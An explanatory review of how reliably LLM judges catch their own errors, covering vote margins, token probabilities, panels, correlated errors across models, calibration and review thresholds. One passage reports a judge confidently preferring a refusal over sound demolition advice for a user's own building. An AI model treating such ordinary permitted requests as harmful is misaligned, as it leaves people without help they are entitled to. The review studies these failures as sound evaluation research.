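When people disagree about an item, comparing the judge's vote share with the human vote share makes more sense than marking the judge's majority verdict right or wrong. If people split evenly, a 5–5 vote by the judge matches them exactly, and a 10–0 vote is off by 0.5.

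The share of human raters who choose each option can mislead if raters have to pick only one. A rater may think a comment could reasonably count as either toxic or not toxic, and LLM judges may resolve such cases differently from people. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) instead consider letting raters select every option they find reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the model chosen by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings.

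Agreement also depends on who the raters are. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowd workers with experts on MultiPref. Where the majorities of the two groups differed, Qwen3.6-35B matched the crowd majority on 46.3% of items and the expert majority on 34.0%. Raters within each group may still agree with one another on such an item, so a unanimous verdict from the judge can be right by one group's label and wrong by the other's.

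## Do other signals catch the errors that the margin misses?

A unanimous error survives resampling because every call uses the same model, the same prompt and the same answer order. Other warning signals either take more information from a call or change one of those three things. For a judge that chooses between two answers, the main options are:

| Signal | Calls needed | What it might reveal when ten votes agree |
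|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | 1 | A preference strong enough to win all ten votes but not overwhelming |
| Confidence stated in words | 1 | Doubt that doesn't change the verdict |
| Order swap | 2 | A preference for one position |
| Reworded rubric | 1 more per version | A verdict that depends on the wording |
| Second judge model | 1 to the other model | A gap in the first model's knowledge, or a taste peculiar to it |

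### The probability of the verdict token

If a judge answers without reasoning, the probability of its verdict token can replace many sampled votes, with no sampling noise. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, measure confidence as the gap between the log probabilities of the two verdicts:

c = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

CAMEL is a judge made by training Qwen3-14B on preference data. It first writes a single token, A or B, and then reasons only if c, the gap between the two tokens' log-probabilities, is below 5. At c = 5 the leading verdict has a probability of 99.3%, so ten votes at temperature 1 would be unanimous 94% of the time, compared with 62% at c = 3 and 99% at c = 7. The score can therefore rank items whose ten votes are all unanimous.

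In the untrained Qwen3-14B and six other models, verdicts with higher scores were more often right, but the trained judge still made many confident errors. The share of errors in the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| Benchmark | Verdicts with c of 5 or more | Wrong among those | Wrong among the rest | Share of all errors with c of 5 or more | Confident errors that reasoning corrected |
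|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67% | 3.0% | 19.0% | 25% | 10 of 61 |
| RM-Bench | 59% | 12.5% | 37.3% | 32% | 385 of 877 |
| JudgeBench | 34% | 22.9% | 42.9% | 21% | 8 of 48 |

The threshold of 5, used alone to flag likely errors, has an AUROC of about 0.73 on RewardBench, 0.67 on RM-Bench and 0.60 on JudgeBench. The full score probably does somewhat better. As with the Qwen2.5 judges described earlier, the signal is weakest on JudgeBench, where the judge makes the most errors.

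In between a fifth and a third of the errors, the judge gave its verdict a probability above 99.3%, and ten votes would have been unanimous on nearly all of them. Zhu and colleagues made the judge reason about those items anyway, with the results shown in the last column. Reasoning corrected 44% of the confident errors on RM-Bench but only about one in six on the other two benchmarks. In one error that it didn't correct, a user asked how best to destroy an old building on their own property. The judge gave a probability of 99.6% that a refusal was better than sound advice on demolition. When made to reason, it still argued that the request was harmful.

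If the judge reasons before its verdict, the final token's probability mostly reflects the last step. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested seven such judges on JudgeBench in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.53 and were close to or below chance for five of the seven. Semantic entropy, which normally compares several sampled replies, averaged 0.61.

### Confidence stated in words

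Asking the judge for its confidence takes only one call and works even when the provider hides token probabilities. In principle, it could expose some unanimous errors, because a judge trained to always vote for the likelier answer might still report only 60% confidence.

Results for stated confidence vary a lot. For Qwen2.5 7B judging without reasoning, Badshah and colleagues found that it had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.50 on three benchmarks, well below that of token probabilities. Radharapu and colleagues found a higher average AUROC of 0.60 for their reasoning judges, about the same as semantic entropy, with a range from 0.47 for Llama 8B to 0.69 for Qwen 32B. Their prompts asked the judge to discuss its uncertainty before the verdict, which may have helped, but model size probably mattered too.

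They also compared stated confidence with the vote share from ten samples at temperature 0.7. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error in 20 of 32 comparisons across eight judges and four datasets, at about a tenth of the cost. The better measure depended on the model. On human preferences, for example, the vote share was much better calibrated for Qwen 32B (an error of 0.07 against 0.19) and much worse for Llama 70B (0.22 against 0.12).

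A signal could be well calibrated and still be poor at picking out the errors. Radharapu and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple linear model that reads the judge's internal activations and predicts whether the verdict is right. On JudgeBench, the probe's calibration error averaged 0.09 across six judges, compared with 0.19 for the vote share. But its average AUROC over the seven judges was only 0.62. The probe also requires labelled verdicts and access to the model's internals.

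None of these tests gives separate results for unanimous verdicts. Two signals with the same AUROC might flag the same errors or different ones, so it is unclear how many unanimous errors stated confidence would catch. Lail's judge was most confident about the dice it had no information about, which is a reason to doubt that stated confidence would catch many.

### Changing the order, the argument or the rubric

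Badshah and colleagues use an order swap as a warning by averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders, much as *TrustJudge* does, and taking the entropy of the average. This entropy ranked errors better than checking whether the two verdicts agree, for all four judges on all three benchmarks.

*Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wagner, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) varies the argument that the judge reads. The judge writes a case for each possible verdict, then reads each case as if it were its own assessment and gives a probability to every verdict. If the probability of A is 0.98 after the case for A and 0.90 after the case for B, the average is 0.94 and the preference for A looks firm. If the probability of A is only 0.05 after the case for B, the average is about 0.5, because the judge follows the argument it has just read.

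Another check is to have the judge write a case for each possible verdict, then measure the probability it gives each verdict after reading each case. This can reveal a weak preference that resampling would miss because the judge's own reasoning always favours the same answer. With n possible verdicts, it takes n calls to write the cases and n² to get the probabilities, which makes 6 calls for two verdicts and 30 for a scale from 1 to 5. Wagner and colleagues found that verdicts that held up under this check were more often right, but they tested older judges, Mixtral and Llama 3. The check would also miss errors caused by a firm false belief, because the judge would stick to its verdict whichever case it read.

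Rewording the rubric can also change a verdict that looks stable, as it sometimes did in Yagubyan's test. Ba and colleagues illustrate how a rubric might matter with a request for an eight-character password, where one of the two answers has ten characters. Their standard rubric asks for the better answer, and their strict one adds that an answer with any material error should lose. A judge that changes its verdict under the strict rubric had probably noticed the wrong length under the standard one but given it too little weight.

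### SCUR: a risk score from a panel

Ba and colleagues combine several of these signals in a score called Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk, or SCUR. It starts from the probability p that judge j gives to answer A on item i under condition c, where a condition is a particular answer order and rubric. A statistical model splits the log-odds of that probability into separate effects:

log(p / (1 − p)) = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ꜀ + κⱼ꜀ + error

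In this model, qᵢ is how strongly the panel prefers answer A on item i, aⱼ is how closely judge j follows the panel, and bⱼ is judge j's general leaning towards A. Changing the condition shifts every judge by δ꜀ and judge j by a further κⱼ꜀. The model uses no reference labels, so qᵢ measures the panel's preference, which may be wrong.

To predict one judge's probability on an item, the method estimates qᵢ from the other judges only. It then computes three signals:

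- preference uncertainty, the entropy of the average prediction, which is highest when the panel is evenly divided or unsure
- measurement cross-entropy, which is high when a judge is unsure or confidently contradicts the prediction made from its peers
- perturbation sensitivity, the amount by which the estimated condition effects would move the predicted probabilities

SCUR converts each signal to a percentile among unlabelled items and combines them:

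SCUR = 1 − [(1 − U)(1 − C)(1 − S)]^(1/3)

One extreme signal is enough to flag a possible error. For example, if U and C are at the 50th percentile and S is at the 99.9th, the score is 0.94.

The next table compares how well three scores predict errors in the panel's majority verdict. Vote entropy uses only the judges' votes, while the middle score is the entropy of the judges' average probability.

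| Benchmark | Judges | Majority wrong | AUROC, vote entropy | AUROC, average probability | AUROC, SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 6 | 19% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 17 | 23% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37% | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| LLMEval² (answer pairs) | 5 | 21% | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

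SCUR beat vote entropy on every benchmark, but about 60% of the average gain came from using probabilities instead of votes. SCUR's AUROC was 0.02 to 0.08 higher than that of the average probability on the three benchmarks with changed conditions, and less than 0.01 higher on HaluEval and MMLU, which had none. This suggests that changing the conditions helps, although the benchmarks differ in other ways. The largest gain, on LLMEval², comes from test sets of only 40 items with about eight errors each.

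Comparing items with identical votes is the more relevant test for unanimous errors. Ba and colleagues matched items on which each judge made the same choice, so vote entropy couldn't distinguish them and had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. SCUR's AUROC averaged 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the average probability and 0.62 for the judges' average individual uncertainty. SCUR also had the highest AUROC on all five benchmarks among items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge chose A but the human label was B, and SCUR was 0.967 because of extreme sensitivity to perturbation.

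That third signal applies the typical effect of a swap or a new rubric to the item's estimated preference, so it is high when a typical change could alter the verdict. It is less direct than its name suggests, because it doesn't check whether this item's verdict actually changed. The judges' answers under the changed conditions affect the signal through qᵢ, which pools their answers from all the conditions.

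The gain over one judge's vote margin would probably be smaller. Each panel member votes once per condition, and its vote for A looks the same whether its probability of choosing A is 0.55 or 0.99. Ten sampled votes from a single judge would already show much of that difference. Changing the conditions could still help a single judge, because it adds information that sampling doesn't. However, the five judges and six conditions used on LLMBar and LLMEval² required 30 calls per item.

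### How much does a second judge add?

A second model could catch an error that the first model makes in every sampled verdict because it lacks the relevant knowledge. How often it does so depends on how much the two models' errors overlap.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors. Its ten main judges were five small open-weight models with two prompts each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten votes worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, averaging 92% on a sample of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Using models from different companies didn't help much. Frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

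Frontier and small judges had a correlation of only 0.07, which might seem to make a small model the ideal second judge. But a small judge is also wrong far more often. Suppose a frontier judge is wrong on 8 of 100 pairs. With the average error rates and correlations from the RewardBench sample, a second judge would disagree with it this often:

| Second judge | Its error rate | Error correlation | Disagrees with the 8 wrong verdicts | Disagrees with the 92 right verdicts |
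|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model | 8% | 0.56 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| A small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 4.4 | 30.4 |

The small judge catches slightly more errors than the frontier judge but raises nearly ten times as many false alarms. As a warning signal, its disagreement has an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.68 for the frontier judge's. Even the frontier judge repeats almost five of the eight errors, though it would repeat fewer than one if the errors were independent.

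*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reaches a similar conclusion with nine larger models from seven families, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such item. The paper also tested whether the set-up was responsible for these shared errors. After rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5, the nine votes were still equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike, reducing that number to 1.9.

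Both studies cover all errors, not just those that the margin misses. The closest evidence on the missed errors comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch picked the 12 most confident errors that one such model, Jev, made on each of seven datasets where human raters had scored text on a scale. Three LLM judges then scored the same 84 items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer exactly.

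Some repetition was expected, because Jev and the LLM judges mostly gave lower scores than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore checked how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong score on other items with the same criterion and human label. At that rate, this bias alone would have led the judges to repeat 50% of the errors, but they repeated almost twice as many. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95%.

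A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, gave a similar result. The LLM judges repeated Decider's confident errors in 218 of 252 verdicts (87%, against 48% expected). Of the 34 verdicts that differed, 20 were even further from the human score, so at most 14 corrected the error. Disagreement between judges can be a useful warning even when both are wrong, but there were few disagreements here.

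The LLM judges were most likely to repeat the errors that Jev made with the highest confidence. A developer who asks for a second opinion only on low-confidence verdicts never checks these errors, but checking them with the LLM judges would rarely have helped. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated passing Jev's less confident verdicts to one of the three LLM judges, accuracy never rose more than 2.7 percentage points above that of the best single judge.

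### Why other studies find less overlap

Tan and colleagues found that one model's unanimous errors on trivia and science questions rarely overlapped with another's. Judges seem to share many more of their unanimous errors, and several differences between the two cases could explain why.

One difference is the number of possible answers. Two models can get a trivia question wrong in different ways, but two judges that both pick the worse of two answers agree. The judge studies also count any wrong verdict, while Tan and colleagues counted only errors that a model repeated in every sample, so they would not count a second model that got the same question wrong with varying answers.

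Factual errors and judging errors may also have different causes. Whether a model can recall an obscure fact depends partly on its training data and size, so two models can easily miss different facts. A judging error often comes from how a model interprets a criterion or weighs one quality against another, and similar training may give models similar tendencies. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest shared training, literal reading of the rubric, a tendency to avoid top scores, and conventions known only to the human raters as possible causes, but their data can't separate them.

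Differences in ability also matter. The errors of frontier and small judges had a correlation of 0.07, so errors can overlap very little when one model is much stronger. Ability can't be the whole explanation, because the small models' errors were less correlated with each other than the frontier models' errors were.

Some of the shared errors may not be errors. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. An LLM judge that repeatedly gives a verdict marked wrong on such an item may be agreeing with a reasonable minority. But rater disagreement can't explain all the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the nine votes were still worth only 2.7 independent ones on items where at least 80% of the human annotators agreed.

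Wrong reference labels have a similar effect, which is largest for accurate judges. Suppose two judges choose between two answers, and each independently makes real mistakes on 5% of items. If 3% of the reference labels are wrong, both judges will usually be marked wrong on those items, and their measured errors will have a correlation of 0.33. If the judges instead made real mistakes on 33% of items, the same bad labels would produce a correlation of only 0.015.

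Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels raised the correlation among their judges only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they ran that check on the small models, where little change is expected, so it doesn't rule out bad labels as part of the reason for the 0.56 correlation among the frontier judges. Rechecking the labels on items that all three got wrong would show how many of those verdicts were real mistakes.

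## How is a margin turned into a probability of error or a rule for review?

A vote share of 0.9 means that nine calls in ten returned the same verdict, not that the verdict has a 90% chance of being right. In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues tried accepting every verdict to which a judge gave a probability above 0.9. For a judge that doesn't reason first, this probability is like the vote share over unlimited calls. Qwen2.5 7B gave a probability above 0.9 on 91% of MT-Bench pairs and was wrong on 25% of those. Llama 3.1 70B did so on 85% of RewardBench pairs and was wrong on 9% of those.

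The gap can be even wider when the judge is nearly certain. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared a judge's token probabilities with the actual winners of 490 answer pairs. In the group of pairs where the judge favoured answer A most strongly, it gave A an average probability of 0.98, but A won only 61% of the time.

A vote share can also be lower than the probability that the majority is right. In Condorcet's model, where voters err independently, a large crowd whose members are each right 70% of the time will split about 70–30, yet its majority will almost always be right. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) studied votes from many different annotators in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*. On one set of sentence pairs labelled by people, the vote share had a calibration error of 16.9 percentage points, mostly because it was too low.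 For a panel of language models, the error was only 1.5 points. Repeated votes from one judge are even less independent, so their share is more likely to be too high.

### Fitting the mapping on labelled items

The simplest method is to run the judge on items with known labels, group the items by vote count and record the error rate in each group. In the earlier mixture of 100 items with five votes each, verdicts were wrong 14% of the time after a 5–0 vote, 25% after 4–1 and 40% after 3–2. A new item with a 4–1 vote then gets an error probability of 25%. Each group needs a fair number of labeled items, because an estimate of 25% from 50 items has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

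Those probabilities lead to a rule for review. If a human check costs $2 and an undetected error costs $10, a check is worth paying for when the chance of error is above 20%. Someone using this judge would review the 4–1 and 3–2 verdicts and accept the 5–0 ones. If an error cost $20, the threshold would be 10%, and every verdict would need review. Both thresholds assume that the reviewer is always right.

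With fewer labels, fitting a curve with one or two parameters is safer. Singer and colleagues use temperature scaling, which applies the formula for sampling temperature to the finished vote shares, raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling. With T = 2, a 9–1 vote gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, instead of 9 to 1, or 90%. But a 10–0 vote stays at 100%, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. Adding one vote to each side before scaling fixes this. The 10–0 vote then has odds of 11 to 1, which T = 2 turns into about 77%.

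### A fitted model with ties

Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the same trick of adding a vote, in a model that also handles ties. The judge compares two answers n times, half the time in each order, and the method counts a votes for A, b for B and c ties. It computes two numbers from the counts:

s = ½ log((a + 1)/(b + 1))

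t = log((c + 1)/(n + 1))

The first measures how far one answer leads, and the second measures how common ties are. The smoothed ratio is 10 to 1 for a 9–0 vote and 6 to 5 for a 5–4 vote, although a plain majority vote treats the two counts alike.

The next step is a Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, a standard way to describe contests that can end in a draw. It gives each possible label a weight:

- A: exp(βs)
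- B: exp(−βs)
- tie: exp(η₀ + γt)

Dividing each weight by the total gives the probabilities. The odds of A against B are the smoothed ratio raised to the power β, so β plays the same role as 1/T in temperature scaling. The other two parameters set how often the correct label is a tie and how much the judge's tie votes count as evidence of a tie.

Dadkhahi and colleagues fit the three parameters on labelled items by minimising the ranked probability score. This score treats the labels as ordered (B, tie, A) and penalises probability placed far from the correct label more than probability placed next to it.

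Finally, the method picks the verdict with the least expected error. Choosing A when the label is B counts as an error of 2, and confusing either with a tie counts as 1. The expected errors are

choose A: P(tie) + 2P(B)

choose tie: P(A) + P(B)

choose B: P(tie) + 2P(A)

This simplifies to choosing A or B only if its probability is above one half, and choosing a tie otherwise.

Here is how the two votes come out with invented parameters (β = 1, η₀ = 1.1, γ = 0.5):

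| Vote | P(A) | P(tie) | P(B) | Expected error of A | Expected error of tie | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.79 | A |
| 5–4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.68 | tie |

After the 5–4 vote, A is still the most likely label, but a tie is the safer verdict even though none of the nine calls returned one.

Dadkhahi and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sampling at temperature 0.5 and using 5% of the items for fitting. These are the mean errors on the same 0-to-2 scale, averaged over 100 random choices of the labelled items:

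| Task | Majority vote, 4 samples | Majority vote, 12 samples | Fitted model, 4 samples | Fitted model, 12 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.487 | 0.451 |
| RewardBench 2 Math | 0.360 | 0.384 | 0.306 | 0.285 |
| RewardBench 2 Safety | 0.373 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.285 |
| Chinese–English translation | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.506 | 0.497 |

The fitted model did better on every task, and extra samples helped it even where they made majority voting worse. But much of the gain on Factuality probably came from learning that ties were common, and majority voting had no labels to learn this from. Dadkhahi and colleagues paired up all the answers to each question and counted two right or two wrong answers as a tie. With one right answer and three wrong ones, half of the pairs are ties, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have an error of about 0.5. Majority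 voting did worse than that, and the fitted model did only slightly better.

The model needs few labels because it has only three parameters. In the two tasks that Dadkhahi and colleagues show in detail, it beat majority voting with 20 labelled items, and the gains levelled off after 60 to 80.

Those labels may not work for another prompt, though. Dadkhahi and colleagues had Gemini judge 336 pairs of translations that people had called ties, using three slightly different wordings of the same instructions. Gemini's tie rate was 12.4% with one wording and 37.6% with another. A model fitted to votes from the first wording would be inaccurate on votes from the second. The fitted parameters also transferred poorly between translation and most RewardBench 2 tasks, though they usually transferred well among the RewardBench 2 tasks.

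### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Often the user needs only a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below some limit, not a probability for each verdict. Suppose 60 labelled items get a unanimous vote and all 60 verdicts are right. If the true error rate of unanimous verdicts were R, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − R)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when R is 4.9%. So the upper bound on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is 4.9%. A single error among the 60 would raise that bound to 7.7%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 unanimous verdicts without an error.

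In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use this calculation to choose a threshold. They start with the strictest threshold and compute the upper limit on the error rate among the labelled verdicts that clear it. If the limit is below the target, they loosen the threshold and test again, keeping the last one that passes. Because the search stops at the first failure, testing many thresholds needs no further correction. With ten votes and two options, there are only six possible margins to test.

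Their confidence measure, Simulated Annotators, averages probabilities instead of counting votes. The judge sees five worked examples from one human annotator and gives a probability for each answer, then does the same for four other annotators. Confidence is the highest average probability any answer gets across the five annotators. With GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, the method had a calibration error of 0.095, compared with 0.217 for a single token probability, and an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64. Badshah and colleagues' test of varied prompts, described earlier, used a version of this method.

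Most of that gain remained when Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' labels with random ones. The calibration error was 0.113 and AUROC was 0.71. Changing the examples between calls therefore seems to have revealed much of the judge's uncertainty, even when the examples didn't imitate real people. Sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the semantic entropy required more computation but mostly did no better than a single token probability.

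Jung and colleagues also arranged judges in a cascade. Mistral 7B judges every item first, GPT-3.5 Turbo judges the items on which Mistral's confidence is too low, and GPT-4 Turbo judges what is left. Each judge has its own confidence threshold, and if none reaches its threshold, the system gives no verdict. On pairs of summaries, with 500 labelled items and a target of 90% agreement with people, the cascade covered 55.7% of the items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 Turbo with a threshold that only met the target on the labelled items covered 57.7% but met the target in just 47.5% of splits. The method doesn't depend on these particular judges, which are now obsolete.

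### What changed in 2026

*SCOPE* replaces Jung and colleagues' guarantee with a weaker one that is easier to meet. For a target error rate α, each wrong verdict accepted in the labelled sample adds 1 − α to a running total, and each right verdict accepted subtracts α. A threshold passes if the total is −1 or lower, which leaves room for one unseen error. The method uses the loosest threshold that passes.

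With a target of 10% and 100 accepted verdicts, this rule allows nine errors in the labelled sample, while the exact limit at 95% confidence allows only four. But *SCOPE* guarantees the 10% error rate only on average over possible labelled samples, so a team that happens to draw an easy sample can end up with a threshold that gives an error rate above 10%.

At a target error rate of 10%, *SCOPE* accepted 25% of Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 54% of Llama 3.1 70B's, with average error rates just under 10%. At 5%, it accepted only 2% and 7%. Its coverage was usually higher than that of a threshold with no safety correction, because *SCOPE* used the order-averaged probabilities described earlier, while the comparison used a single order. The extra coverage therefore came from the better score, since on the same score a correction can only reduce coverage. The rule would also work with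 vote counts pooled over both orders, but it would treat all unanimous verdicts alike.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, question an assumption behind the 2024 method, that errors become rarer as confidence rises. In their tests, GPT-4's agreement with people sometimes fell as its confidence increased. They trained a small neural network to rank right verdicts above wrong ones. (The margin in their title is a gap between scores during training, not between votes.)

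The network helped, but it did not meet the target on every dataset. The target was at least 85% agreement in 90% of splits. A cascade ending in GPT-OSS-120B reached 85% agreement in 94.8% of splits on AlpacaEval and 92.7% on Chatbot Arena, but in only 79.2% on summaries and 51.6% on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Simulated Annotators did so in 46.9% of splits on HH-RLHF. Part of the shortfall may come from how Jin and colleagues counted successes, since agreement on a limited test set can fall below 85% by chance when the true rate is slightly above it. The method also needs 155 calls per item, because the network uses the judge's probability under every subset of the five examples from each of five annotators.

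In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues describe a system that searches the web when a judge isn't confident whether an answer to a factual question is right or wrong, instead of sending the item straight to a person. The judge tries again with the top three results, and the system accepts the new verdict only if it meets a second threshold. With a 20% limit on errors, the search and second verdict raised Qwen3-8B's coverage on one set of questions from 7% to 82%. On another set, tightening the limit from 20% to 5% reduced the same judge's coverage from 74% to essentially zero.

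A search can supply facts that resampling cannot. But the system searches only when the judge is uncertain, so it does not catch errors the judge makes confidently in the first round.

### When the guarantees fail

All these methods assume that new items and labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that only chance decides which items end up in the labelled sample. If, in the earlier mixture of 100 items, the number the judge usually gets wrong (p = 0.1) doubles from 15 to 30 while the number of easy ones falls from 70 to 55, the error rate among unanimous verdicts rises from 14% to 29%. But the share of items with unanimous verdicts falls only from 64% to 62%, so a user who monitored only the margins would probably miss the shift and would need fresh labels to detect it.

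Such a shift is likely when developers train a model against the judge, because training rewards any answer the judge wrongly prefers. A new prompt, temperature or judge version also requires new labels. Some changes do less harm. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, most of the top results had changed, but the error rates stayed within the limits.

Errors at the top of the ranking cause a different failure. If 14% of unanimous verdicts are wrong and the target is 10%, Jung and colleagues' search should fail at its first test and accept nothing, however many labels it has. *SCOPE* can continue past that failed test and accept a looser threshold if the error rate there is low enough. But the accepted verdicts then include the unanimous errors, which the user still can't identify.

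The guarantee also fails if someone picks the rule after seeing how it performs on the labelled items. Dooskin's unanimity rule had a kappa of 0.349 on the A/B tests used to calibrate it and −0.100 on the held-out ones.

### Buying fewer votes

Most items don't need the full number of calls. Sampling can stop as soon as the runner-up can't catch up, an idea that *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) traces to statistical work from 1959. In a planned vote of ten, a 6–0 lead settles the verdict, but the margin could still end anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0.

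Another rule, which *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) uses for question answering, stops sampling when the leading answer is unlikely to lose its majority in a longer run. It first treats every long-run share for the leader as equally likely. After v₁ votes for the leader and v₂ for the runner-up, the share follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and sampling stops when enough of that distribution lies above one half. If the requirement is 95%, sampling from a judge stops at 4–0 (96.9%) when the first calls all agree, and at 6–1 (96.5%) when one early call disagrees.

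A judge that always makes the same mistake also stops after four calls. A 4–0 vote from this rule isn't equivalent to a 10–0 vote. Anyone who samples in stages should fit the mapping from votes to error rates on labelled items sampled in the same way.

Sampling only where estimates are uncertain can eliminate many runs when the goal is an overall result. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs per item, it removed 57% to 97% of the runs without changing the overall conclusions. The method in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) similarly allocates more calls to the items whose scores vary most.

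*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) shows a risk of this approach. In simulated calls to two judges, choosing the next item adaptively matched the accuracy of equal sampling with 81% to 88% fewer calls. But when the statistical model didn't suit the scores, adaptive sampling narrowed its 90% intervals sooner, and they contained the true value in only 13% to 23% of runs.

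### Training on the votes

When verdicts become training data, developers can drop those decided by a narrow vote or give them less weight. There is little direct evidence on whether this helps when the votes are repeated samples from one judge. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) kept only the 307 of 382 answer pairs on which two passes of its judge agreed. The trained model improved, but that doesn't show whether leaving out the other 75 pairs helped.

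*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) trained models to prefer their own most common answer to a problem, so the votes were on answers instead of verdicts. Weighting each training example by its vote margin consistently beat weighting all examples equally. Requiring the leading answer to have 50% of the votes instead of 10% raised accuracy after training by 1.92%. Requiring 70% gave cleaner training pairs but fewer of them.

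*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of a judge. It trains a generative reward model on the model's own verdicts, sampling eight per answer pair. The method adds the vote margin, positive for one answer and negative for the other, to the average of the pair's labels from earlier rounds. The sign of the sum becomes the new label, so a narrow vote can't easily overturn consistent earlier labels. If the sum is zero, the pair gives no reward.

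Training Qwen3-8B on plain majority verdicts raised its average score on five benchmarks from 70.9 to 71.7. The full method, which also rewards critiques that resemble each other, reached 73.5, above the 72.5 from training on human labels. Removing the history lowered the score by 3.2 points and removing the current margin lowered it by 1.2, so consistency over time mattered more than the size of the latest majority. Liang and colleagues had used human labels to discard pairs that the model already got right all eight times, but they kept the pairs it got wrong all eight times, where a majority label reinforces the mistake.

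Researchers disagree about how to treat close votes among several people. *VPO* (2024) trains for a smaller gap between the two answers when the vote is close, and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives inconsistent pairs very little weight. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) gives ambiguous items more weight, on the grounds that they contain more information about how people differ. That argument is weaker for a single LLM judge, because the earlier tests found that its split votes rarely track human disagreement.

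Dropping narrow votes also reduces the share of chance errors far more than the share of consistent errors, which are more harmful. In the mixture of 100 items, about 5% of the majority verdicts are wrong by chance and 15% because of consistent mistakes. If a developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts, chance errors fall to 0.2% of the training data, but consistent errors still make up 14%. Consistent errors are more harmful because they train the new model towards whatever the judge wrongly prefers, while chance errors favour no particular kind of answer and partly cancel out.
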